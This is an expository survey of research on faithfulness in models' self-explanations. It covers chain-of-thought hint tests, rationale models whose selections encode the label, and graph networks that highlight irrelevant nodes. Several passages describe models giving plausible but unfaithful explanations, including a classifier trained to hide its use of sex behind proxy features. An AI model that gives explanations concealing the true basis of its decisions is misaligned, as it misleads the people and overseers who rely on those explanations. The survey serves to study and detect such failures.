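# When prediction loss leaves a model's self-explanations underdetermined

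## What an explanation should report, and what a task loss measures

Many machine-learning models output an explanation along with their answer. A model that screens loan applications may return "refuse" with the phrase "income too low". A model that sorts medical notes may highlight words in them, and a language model usually writes out reasoning before its final answer. The term "explanatory output" covers all of these forms. Loan applicants use explanations to contest refusals and engineers use them to look for faults, so it matters whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

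Engineers train such models by running them on examples, computing a penalty called the loss, and adjusting the numbers inside the model (its parameters) to reduce it. The task loss is the penalty that depends only on the model's answer and the correct answer. For a model that outputs probabilities, it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A lending model that gave 0.9 to "approve" for an applicant who repaid has a task loss of −ln 0.9, about 0.105, whatever explanation came with the approval. The mechanism is the computation inside the model that causes its answer. If a lending model approves applicants from one part of town and refuses those from another, its mechanism uses the postcode, even if all its letters to applicants are about income.

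### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what caused the model's answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the lending model refuses an applicant because of her postcode. A letter that names the postcode is faithful, while one that cites a low income is unfaithful but plausible, especially if her income is low. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confused the two qualities, and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Because the explanation then has legal consequences, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

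People cannot determine which explanations are faithful by judging them on their own opinion. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if people understood the model, "interpretation would be unnecessary". For the same reason, nobody can write the correct explanations for a model to learn from; people can only supply the reasons they themselves would give. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that highlight evidence in a text, scores agreement with human highlights separately from faithfulness, because a model can highlight the passages a person would choose without having relied on them.

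Usefulness is also a poor guide to whether an explanation describes the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, since the sensible-looking ones appear with correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection with the computation.

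They also ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it is wrong. Researchers still disagree about how much it may leave out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine, though it need not mention every internal computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) is more lenient. It argues that text compresses the underlying reasoning, and that an explanation that omits a factor may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. If income and postcode both counted against an applicant and the letter mentions only income, it fails the stricter standard but may meet the looser one. The task loss doesn't measure whether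 an explanation meets either standard.

### Testing the link between explanation and answer

Researchers cannot simply look up a model's mechanism, so they test how its explanation relates to its answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) define three such relations for chain-of-thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its final answer. The definitions also apply to other explanations. X denotes the input, E the explanation and A the model's answer.

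An explanation E is sufficient if the answer A can be recovered from it alone. Formally, little uncertainty about A remains once E is known, so H(A|E) is low. For example, a stranger could infer a refusal from "income below our minimum" but not from "we considered all the circumstances".

An explanation E is complete if, once E is known, the input X provides almost no further information about the answer A, meaning that I(X;A|E) is close to zero. If two loan applicants are both given the reason "moderate income" but their postcodes still help predict which of them got the loan, the explanation is incomplete.

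Necessity means that changing the explanation changes the answer. If replacing "steady income" with "no income" in the text from which the model computes its decision leaves the approval unchanged, the explanation was not necessary. Transcripts alone cannot show necessity, because testing it requires an intervention.

Jia and colleagues stress that the three properties are logically independent. For example, a reason composed after the decision can be sufficient without being necessary, and a reason the decision does depend on can still omit the postcode. A model that approves everybody trivially satisfies completeness with any text, because nothing is left to predict. Terms also vary between papers. DeYoung and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" for the drop in the answer's probability after someone deletes the highlighted words, which is closer to necessity than to completeness as defined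 here.

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer who has read a model's explanation predicts the model's answers to altered inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect the model to answer "yes" for penguins too, and if it does, the explanation is precise even though that answer is wrong. In the lending case, a letter that blames income should let the applicant predict what happens if she earns more. Altered inputs matter because an explanation can help an observer predict the original answer simply by giving it away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a correction for this problem into their measure in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

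An explanation can be faithful without being simulatable. As Chen and colleagues observe, a printout of all the model's parameters is perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could predict anything from it. They also found that the precision of explanations did not correlate with their plausibility in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Training a model on human approval of its explanations may therefore do little to improve their predictive value.

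### Why the loss cannot choose between explanations

The argument that a task loss leaves explanations underdetermined has two premises. The first, which is true by definition, is that the task loss depends only on the model's answer and the correct answer. The second is that the model's design allows two parameter settings that give the same answer to every input but different explanations for at least some inputs. Both settings then have the same loss, so ranking models by loss alone gives no reason to prefer the one with the faithful explanations. More data of the same kind does not help, because each new example adds another term that depends only on answers.

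D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Incidental choices such as the random seed then determine which predictor the pipeline returns. Testing their predictors in new conditions exposed the differences, because the answers diverged. Explanations are harder to check this way, because two models can give the same answers in every condition and still explain themselves differently.

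The argument depends on its second premise, which can fail. For example, a scoring formula might add points for income and postcode, with those points serving as the explanation. The explanation is then the computation itself, so the same formula could not have a second explanation. But the training data may not determine the formula. If income and postcode always go together in the data, only their combined weight affects the loss, so two equally accurate formulas can divide that weight differently. Each explanation is faithful to its own formula, but the two contradict each other. The loss can therefore leave both the mechanism and the report of it undetermined, but only the gap in the report makes an explanation unfaithful.

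Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, a company with its own interpretable language model. They write that standard training optimises for prediction, so a model's verbal explanations have "no reason to match its internal computations". This follows from the premises if it means that the loss provides no such reason. Whether training provides some other reason is an empirical question.

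### Three arrangements, and one lender

How much the loss leaves undetermined depends on where the explanation appears relative to the answer. In an invented example, a lender's file on past borrowers records each person's income (high or low) and postcode (north or south). Everyone with a high income lives in the north, and everyone with a low income lives in the south. Nine in ten northern borrowers repaid, compared with one in ten southern borrowers, and the correct answer is "approve" for those who repaid. The lowest average loss any model can achieve is 0.325, by giving approval a probability of 0.9 in the north and 0.1 in the south. A model can reach this loss using either income or postcode.

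**Parallel.** The model produces the explanation beside the answer. One part of the network turns the record into an internal summary, an answer head turns the summary into a probability of approval, and a separate explanation head turns the same summary into one of four stock reasons. If ψ stands for the parameters of the explanation head and L for the task loss, then ∂L/∂ψ = 0, exactly and at every step, because ψ plays no part in computing the answer. The head keeps its random starting values. Its outputs may still shift during training as the summary changes, but the loss gives them no direction. The lender gets the best possible predictions with arbitrary reasons attached. (The exact zero holds only for a separate head. A language model that writes answers and explanations with the same parameters will change its explanations as it trains on answers, though still without any penalty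 for a false one.)

The usual remedy is a second loss, which trains the explanation on reasons that people wrote. The lender might use old letters by its loan officers. The explanation head now receives a gradient, which trains it to imitate those letters. If the officers wrote about income but the model uses the postcode, the model's letters will read well but be false. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, conclude that such training produces very convincing explanations "with no regard for faithfulness", since the annotators have no insight into how the model operates. Using one network for both tasks doesn't help much. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, note that a large enough model could learn to answer and to imitate human reasons equally well without relying on shared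 information in its parameters.

In a **bottleneck** design, the model computes the answer from the explanation alone. One network turns the record into a stock reason, and a second network, which has no access to the record, turns the reason into a decision. If the lender trains the two together, the loss does constrain the explanation, but only by favoring reasons that preserve the record's information about the correct answer. The lowest loss the second network can reach is H(Y|E), where Y is the correct answer. This is never below H(Y|X), the lowest loss reachable from the full record, and the two are equal when the reason preserves all of that information.

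Suppose the four stock reasons are "high income", "low income", "long employment" and "missed payments". The first network could correctly use the two about income. It could also send "long employment" for every northerner and "missed payments" for every southerner, while the second network learns to approve the first group and refuse the second. The loss is 0.325 either way, even though the lender's file has no information on employment or payments. Any of the 24 ways of shuffling the four reasons gives the same loss, provided the second network's decisions change to match.

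The false reasons even pass the tests for sufficiency, completeness and necessity, because those tests treat the explanation as a signal and do not check what its words mean. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs distinguish causal faithfulness, where the explanation correctly identifies a variable inside the model and its effect on the output, from semantic faithfulness, where the human description of that variable is also right. The bottleneck provides the causal link between explanation and answer but does not guarantee that the description is right. As a result, models that select words can show label encoding, where the choice of word signals the answer though the word itself is uninformative. Models built on concept scores can show leakage, where a score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim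 that needs checking for each model.

A bottleneck can also lower accuracy, because human reasons are rarely self-contained. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5, a small language model from Google, to answer multiple-choice commonsense questions from only the answer choices and human-written reasons. On the harder version of the dataset, it got 68.6% right, compared with 80.8% when the input also included the question. On another dataset, whose annotators were told to write self-contained reasons, including the question raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

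In a **bypass**, the answer can draw on both the input and the explanation. Ordinary chain-of-thought allows this because the prompt remains available while the model writes its answer. Jia and colleagues describe two routes, one from prompt to reasoning to answer and one directly from prompt to answer. Hint tests look for signs that the model used the direct route. They add a cue to the prompt and, when the cue changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it.

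For the lender, let s be +1 for a northern postcode and −1 for a southern one, and let t be +1 if the written reason is "high income" and −1 if it is "low income". The model approves with log-odds a·s + b·t, where a measures its reliance on the record and b its reliance on the reason. If the reasons report income correctly, s and t are equal for every borrower in the file, so the loss depends only on the sum a + b. The loss is lowest when a + b = ln 9, about 2.2, but this does not determine a and b separately. The decision could depend only on the record (a = 2.2, b = 0) or only on the reason (a = 0, b = 2.2). Since the reason is derived from the record, it adds no information about repayment, and the model can minimise the loss without using it. On harder problems, a model may need written steps to complete a calculation, and then using them lowers the loss.

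### What the loss permits and what training produces

An underdetermined explanation can still be good. The starting point and the update rule used in training both affect which of the equally good solutions it reaches. The bypass model is a small example. Because s and t are always equal, the loss has the same slope in a as in b, so gradient descent with a common step size changes both by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. The table shows the result from three starting points, and what happens to a northern applicant when someone replaces the reason "high income" with "low income".

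| Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Loss on the file | Approval probability after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2.1, 0.1 | 0.325 | 88% |
| 0, 0 | 1.1, 1.1 | 0.325 | 50% |
| 0, 2 | 0.1, 2.1 | 0.325 | 12% |

Before the swap, all three models give this applicant 90%. In a real language model, pretraining sets the starting point, and there is some evidence that the starting point matters there too. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 40 reasoning tasks, the causal importance of a small model's reasoning after training on final answers correlated with its importance before training (0.40). The same was true of its sufficiency (0.62).

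The rest of the training objective can matter as much as the explanation labels. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict how its answer would change if a cue were removed from the prompt. They took the labels from the model's behaviour before this training and did not update them as the behaviour drifted. When they added a term that kept the model's answers close to the original ones, its explanations fitted its new behaviour better than the old behaviour behind the labels. Where the two conflicted, the explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without the term, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

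Guo and colleagues then copied internal activations from one prompt to another and measured the effect on answers and on explanations. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model with the added term and at 0.527 in the model without it, which suggests that the first model had come to use much of the same computation to answer and to explain. The reason is less clear. The researchers' main hypothesis is that the labels must stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training, but their learning-rate experiments produced some evidence against it.

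Commercial models also do better than the argument alone would suggest. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to judge short case descriptions (whether a patient has heart disease, for instance) and explain each judgement. Other models then predicted the answers to similar cases, with and without the explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, so they seem to contain information specific to the model that wrote them. These models were trained on far more than a task loss for such judgements, and the result doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let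 a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

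## Models that select the words they predict from

Some models explain a decision about a text by highlighting the words it is based on. Usually, a generator network reads the whole text and selects some of its words, and a predictor network computes the answer from those words alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design and called the selected words a rationale.

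### The generator and the predictor

For each word of a text, the generator outputs a probability of selecting it. A random draw from these probabilities produces a binary mask z, in which z_t is 1 if the predictor will receive word t and 0 if it won't. Lei and colleagues trained the two networks together on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. Nothing in the training data marked which words explained a rating. For a single rating, the training cost was

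(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The squared error is the task loss. The next term adds λ₁ for every selected word, which keeps rationales short. The last term adds λ₂ for every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. Later versions, which classify texts, replace the squared error with cross-entropy, the −ln p loss of the lending example. Because a word is either in or out, ordinary gradients cannot pass through the selection, so Lei and colleagues sampled masks and made those with a lower total across the three terms more probable. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that the gradient estimates from this sampling can vary a lot, because a text has so many possible masks.

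The design guarantees that the predictor receives only the selected words, so a user who sees "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" beside a high rating for appearance knows that the predictor used no other words. In the original experiments, the selections also looked sensible. When the generator selected 14% of the text to explain ratings for appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that ranked words by attention. For palate, the generator's figure was 80%.

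### Selections that carry the answer

The predictor's input shows where the selected words are in the text as well as what they are, so the generator can encode the label in its selection. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this degeneration. In its simplest example, the generator works out the label of each text, then selects the first word if the label is 0 and the last word if it is 1. The predictor can then be right every time using only the word's position. Selecting a period for positive texts and a comma for negative ones works equally well.

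The guarantee still holds in these cases because the comma is the predictor's only input. But the generator processes the entire text, and its choice of the comma encodes the label without including the words that support it.

The loss can allow many such codes. Suppose that the full text always determines whether a review is positive or negative, and that every review contains the same ten uninformative tokens, such as a period, a comma and the word "the". The generator can select any of the ten for positive reviews and any of the other nine for negative reviews, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 one-token codes. With each code, the predictor can learn to give the correct label a probability of 1, so the task loss is −ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value.

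The penalties for length and fragmentation make this problem worse. A single token in the middle of a text incurs a penalty of λ₁ + 2λ₂, while the six-word phrase about the ruby beer incurs 6λ₁ + 2λ₂. If informative evidence takes several words, the codes therefore have the lower total loss. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. If the input determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, the optimal solution under joint training with a length penalty selects at most one feature per input.

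Lei and colleagues' model evidently did not learn such a code for most reviews. Yu, Chang and colleagues suggest that predicting a rating gives the generator more feedback than predicting a class, which makes codes less likely to arise. They found partial codes when they turned the beer ratings into two classes. One negative review described a cloudy, yellow beer that looked "pretty gross". From this review, a version of the model whose generator also received a predicted label selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

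### How selection creates a correlation

A period occurs in positive and negative reviews alike, so it isn't associated with either in the data. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that a predictor can still learn such an association because of how its input was selected. If T is an uninformative pattern and Y is the label, then P(Y|T) = P(Y) in the data. But the predictor trains on what a particular generator g has selected, so it learns P(Y|T,g), which can differ from P(Y).

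For example, suppose that half the reviews are positive and every review contains a period and a comma. Early in training, the generator happens to select the period in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, and the comma in the rest. The predictor can then reduce its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673 by assigning "positive" a probability of 60% when it receives a period and 40% when it receives a comma. This rewards the generator for selecting the period more often in positive reviews and less often in negative ones. At 90% and 10% the loss is 0.325, and at 100% and 0% it is zero.

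Liu and colleagues tested how readily a predictor picks up such associations. They used beer reviews labelled positive or negative for aroma, and removed accuracy from the generator's objective, so that it selected a random 10% of each text. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training set, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. To check whether the fragments contained enough sentiment to justify this accuracy, the researchers also gave them to the full-text predictor. It got only about 58% right, where guessing would get 50%.

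On the validation set, however, the predictor trained on fragments did poorly. A generator that ignores the label can't systematically encode it, so much of the 95% probably came from memorising chance patterns in the training texts. The 58% may also understate the sentiment in the fragments, because the full-text predictor had never trained on inputs with most of the words missing. The experiment shows that a predictor will fit uninformative selections, which can start the feedback between the two networks. It doesn't show that the networks settle on a code that works for new texts.

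Jethani and colleagues found that a model's choice of which pixels to select can act as a code for its prediction. They tested L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor jointly, on images of handwritten digits. Its predictor identified the digit in 96.0% of test images from a single selected pixel. They then gave the same selections to EVAL-X, an evaluator they had trained on randomly masked images. Random masks don't encode the digit, so EVAL-X could learn only what the pixel values implied. It identified 11.4% of the digits correctly, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

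In text models the evidence for codes is less direct. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. On news stories in four topics, it correctly predicted 41% of the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model, compared with 25% by chance. For the model of Jain and colleagues, which trains its selector and predictor separately, it correctly predicted 35%. They point out that this shows the signal was available to both predictors but doesn't prove that either used it.

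Larger pretrained networks seem more prone to the problem. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared Google's pretrained language model BERT with a small recurrent network. They scored the overlap between selected words and human highlights by F1, which combines the share of selected words that people highlighted with the share of highlighted words that the model selected. On aroma, the standard design scored 41.8 with the small network and 32.0 with BERT. In 48% of test reviews, the BERT version gave the right answer from a rationale that contained at most a fifth of the highlighted words and was at least 30% punctuation and function words such as articles. The researchers attribute this to BERT's final layers, which give all the words in a text similar internal representations, so the generator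 has difficulty telling them apart.

### A definition of encoding

Punctuation codes are easy to recognise, but other codes use sensible words. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave a definition that covers both. Let v be a set of positions in the input, a the values at those positions, and E_v the event that the generator selects exactly v. An explanation is encoding if, for selections that occur with more than zero probability, the label y still depends on E_v after the values are known:

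P(y | x_v = a, E_v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The paper's example is a system that distinguishes pneumonia from a cold. It selects the patient's height if pneumonia is likely given the full record, and hair colour if it is not. A height of 170 cm is not evidence for or against pneumonia, so almost all the information about the diagnosis comes from which feature the system selected.

A less obvious case has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. Suppose a generator selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, so that it always picks whichever of the two the label depends on. Someone who knows only that a = 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, since half the time a is irrelevant. Someone who also knows that the generator selected a should give it 0.9, because the selection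 implies that c is 1, even though the explanation doesn't include c.

Jethani and colleagues call an input like c a control-flow feature. In their medical example, an abnormal level of troponin (a marker of heart injury) in a patient with chest pain means that a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A model that highlights the scan or the X-ray but not the troponin result does not show why it chose that image. Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training with a length penalty favours leaving such features out. On three synthetic datasets, jointly trained methods selected the control-flow feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

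If an explanation is not encoding, its values contain all the information about the label that the selection conveys, so a reader can interpret it from those values alone. Encoding also occurs without joint training. When Puli and colleagues prompted a language model for non-encoding explanations of the sentiment of texts, it still produced encoding ones.

### Remedies and what they exclude

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor only on randomly masked inputs, as with EVAL-X, so the predictor cannot learn a code based on position or punctuation. It then trains the generator to select inputs from which this predictor does well. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy, and EVAL-X reached 86.7% using REAL-X's selections. Two radiologists ranked the highlights of four methods on chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the next-best method.

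Subtler encoding can persist under this training if the selection must be very short. In the example with a, b and c, suppose the explanation may contain only one input. A predictor that uses only what the values imply has an average loss of 0.44 when the generator switches between a and b, and 0.61 when it always shows a. Training therefore favors the encoding selection, which switches between a and b, even though c remains hidden.

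Yu, Chang and colleagues' remedy, complement control, adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and penalises the generator unless this network's loss exceeds the predictor's by a set margin. This rules out the simple first-word and last-word code, because that code leaves all the real evidence in the unselected words. On the review of the cloudy beer, the full model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". The researchers proved that a rationale that is sufficient and compact and leaves little evidence behind minimises the new objective. But the proof does not show that the predictor uses the evidence in such a rationale.

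*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes class-wise adversarial selection, which trains generators against each other. To find evidence for "negative", one generator selects words from negative reviews, and a second selects words from positive reviews that are meant to pass for the same kind of evidence. A discriminator is trained to distinguish the two selections. Selecting commas doesn't help the first generator, because the second can select them too. If "gross" occurs in 30% of negative reviews and 2% of positive ones, the second generator can select it in at most 2% of its reviews, so the word remains a good signal. At the optimum, the generators select words that are more common in the class they are meant to support. The proof assumes that the generator selects each word independently and that words occur independently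 of each other within each class, which is not true of ordinary prose.

In another approach, known as FR, the generator and the predictor share one encoder, the part of a network that turns words into internal representations. Because the shared encoder also has to process full texts, it is less likely to specialise in a few uninformative fragments. The loss still doesn't rule out a code between the generator and the predictor. Liu and colleagues rate FR as the strongest earlier remedy for degeneration and use it as a baseline for their own.

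Their method adds an attacker, a network that selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a period as positive, the attacker can select the period in a negative review. The predictor then trains to output 50% for each label on whatever the attacker selects. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard design, which suggests that these predictors had learned patterns that occur in both classes. After the additional training, the attacker succeeded around 50% of the time, close to chance.

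Negative reviews can contain real praise, which the attacker will also find. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor can still learn to treat praise as positive. If praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor is trained on it with a target of 1 at least as often as with a target of 0.5, so its output settles at 0.75 or above. The same applies to a period used as a code for "positive". If the attacker selects the period in every negative review, the output settles at exactly 0.75. The attacker therefore doesn't rule the code out, since it still gives correct answers, but its loss is −ln 0.75, about 0.29, while words that occur only in positive reviews can reach a loss of zero.

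The table gives F1 scores for the two approaches, separately and combined. The percentages are the approximate share of words selected.

| Task | Standard | Shared encoder | Attacker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance, 10% | 48.8 | 50.8 | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma, 20% | 49.8 | 69.4 | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Beer palate, 20% | 58.8 | 51.7 | 59.7 | 53.7 |
| Hotel service, 10% | 33.5 | 44.8 | 47.1 | 47.7 |

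On hotel service, the standard model answered 97.5% of cases correctly and the version with the attacker 97.0%, so accuracy did not reveal the difference between their rationales. The version with the attacker improved on the standard design in all nine beer settings and on two graph datasets. However, the text experiments used a single random seed. Agreement with human highlights also measures plausibility, so a comma scores badly but a code made of sensible words might not.

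*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents a design with a measurable interpretability guarantee. A classifier called Arthur receives part of an input from one of two selectors. Merlin selects parts that help Arthur find the right class, and Morgana selects parts that mislead it. Arthur isn't told which selector sent the part, and it may answer "don't know". Suppose Merlin sends only the sea from pictures of boats and only the sky from pictures of islands, though both kinds of picture contain both. Morgana can then send the sky from a boat picture, which Arthur would label an island. To avoid such errors, Arthur has to stop relying on sea and sky, and Merlin has to select features that distinguish boats from islands.

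The guarantee concerns precision, the probability that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be Arthur's error rate with Merlin's features and ε_s the rate at which Morgana fools him, each taken for the worse of the two classes. If the classes are equally common and Morgana is as good at finding features as Merlin, then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s)

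The number κ measures how unevenly a set of features can be spread between the classes. With ε_c = 5% and ε_s = 2%, the guaranteed precision is 93% if κ is 1 but only 78% if κ is 10.

Wäldchen and colleagues show why κ matters with fourteen imaginary pictures. In class A, six pictures each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six pieces of fruit. In class B, six pictures each show a different one of those pieces of fruit, and a seventh shows all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so no single fish or fruit indicates the class. But if Merlin sends fish for A and fruit for B, Arthur is right on twelve of the fourteen pictures, and Morgana can fool him only on the two that show six objects. Here κ is 6. The same strategy defeats complement control, because nothing is left in a picture of one fish once the generator has selected the fish. There is currently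 no way to confirm that κ is small for a real dataset, although the researchers conjecture that it would be computationally hard for Merlin to exploit a large κ.

The researchers also tried to make the system hide discrimination. Using census records, they trained Arthur to accept only men, allowed Merlin to send one feature, and penalised it for sending "sex". Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin sent "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from these features. With Morgana, Merlin went back to sending "sex". A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the system no longer discriminated effectively. The researchers had first removed marital status and relationship from the records. When they left these in, Merlin could use them to convey sex because they are correlated with it in the data. The guarantee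 ensures that a feature is informative about the class, and a postcode can be informative even when it stands in for something else. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the same game to concepts instead of parts of the input.

### Decisions made inside the generator

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, argue that some remedies leave the basic problem in place. They imagine a generator that contains a black-box classifier. The generator uses it to decide on a label, then signals that label to the predictor by selecting the first word of the text for positive or the first two for negative. Complement control would require the generator to select the real evidence too, which would make the rationale longer and more convincing to a reader. But the generator could still include the opening words, and the predictor could ignore everything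 else.

In another of their examples, the generator selects the three most negative words whenever its hidden classifier predicts "negative". A person would find this rationale reasonable, but it doesn't explain the prediction, because the hidden classifier might have used anything in the text. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar case with a film review whose writer found a history of Iran interesting but was "disappointed" by its length. The generator classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", which it has learned to associate with bad reviews, and passes on only "disappointed". This would count as encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition if knowing that the generator selected "disappointed" gives more information about the label than knowing only that the review contains the word.

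To test whether people could understand a generator's selections, Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms and kept the cases where the model's prediction stayed the same. The selected words changed in 34% of these cases for one model and 23% for another. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students with machine-learning experience then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, about chance level. This shows that the generators were hard to predict, but not that they used codes.

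Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a decision only if people also understand how the generator chose it. People who see a highlight assume either that it summarises the evidence before a decision or that it supports a decision already made, and a jointly trained generator guarantees neither. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose changing the order, so that the model first predicts from the full text, then selects words and checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. Since the selection comes after the decision, the choice of words cannot have supplied the answer, and accuracy does not suffer. The highlighted words are enough to produce the answer, but unselected words may also have influenced it, which the original design ruled out.

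## Graph networks that highlight irrelevant nodes

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A molecule, for example, can be described as a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds. Graph classification assigns a label to a whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. A graph neural network does this by repeatedly updating each node's list of numbers using its neighbours' lists, then combining the lists from all the nodes into one prediction.

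A self-explainable graph network works much like the generator and predictor for text. An extractor e gives each node or edge of a graph G a relevance score between 0 and 1. The parts with high scores form a subgraph R, which serves as the explanation, and a classifier g computes the prediction, g(e(G)), from R. Researchers have proposed such networks for drug discovery, where a chemist may take the highlighted atoms as the reason a molecule is toxic.

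Early tests gave reason to doubt graph networks' self-explanations. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the explanations of several models with random subgraphs of the same size. One model classified every graph in a synthetic dataset correctly, but its predictions changed more when it received only its own explanation than when it received only a random subgraph (0.50 against 0.42, where 0 means no change). That model compares graphs with learned prototypes, then translates the match into a subgraph, and the researchers suggest that errors in this translation may explain the result. The networks discussed below classify from the subgraph itself, so they have no such step.

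### The smallest explanation that keeps the label

Most of these networks add a penalty for large explanations to the classification loss. In a network called SMGNN, the penalty is mainly (λ₁/|V|) Σ p_u, where p_u is the relevance score of node u and |V| is the number of nodes. A further term is meant to push scores towards 0 or 1. GSAT, a widely used alternative, penalises scores for differing from a baseline r:

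λ Σ [p_u ln(p_u/r) + (1 − p_u) ln((1 − p_u)/(1 − r))]

A node with a score of r adds nothing to this sum, and a node with a score of 1 adds λ ln(1/r).

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, worked out which explanations minimise these losses. They assumed that the network is perfectly accurate, that its scores are all-or-nothing, and that its classifier gives the correct label to any graph it receives, including a fragment of a larger one. Under these assumptions, the loss is lowest exactly when every explanation is the smallest subgraph with the same label as the full graph. They call such a subgraph a trivial explanation.

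A trivial explanation can be very good. If a graph's label depends on whether it contains a certain pattern, such as a ring of five nodes, the trivial explanation for a positive graph is the ring itself, and nothing in the rest of the graph could change the label.

Trivial explanations are less useful for other tasks. Consider one model that checks whether a graph has any edge and another that checks whether every node has one. If a graph passes both checks, any single edge is a trivial explanation for either model, so a user cannot tell from it which rule the model follows. If a graph has three nodes and only two are joined, the second model returns "no" because the third node is isolated. But any of the three nodes would be a trivial explanation, since a node on its own has no edge.

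### Irrelevant nodes at the lowest possible loss

These explanations at least have the right label when considered alone. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that this connection between explanation and label also disappears if the classifier can learn any rule for turning subgraphs into labels.

In their example, each graph has red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node that are not connected to anything. The label is 1 if the graph has more blue nodes than red, and 0 otherwise. Since every graph contains the green and violet nodes, neither is evidence for either label. But the extractor can compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, then select green for label 0 and violet for label 1. The classifier then only has to learn which colour goes with which label for the network to predict every label correctly.

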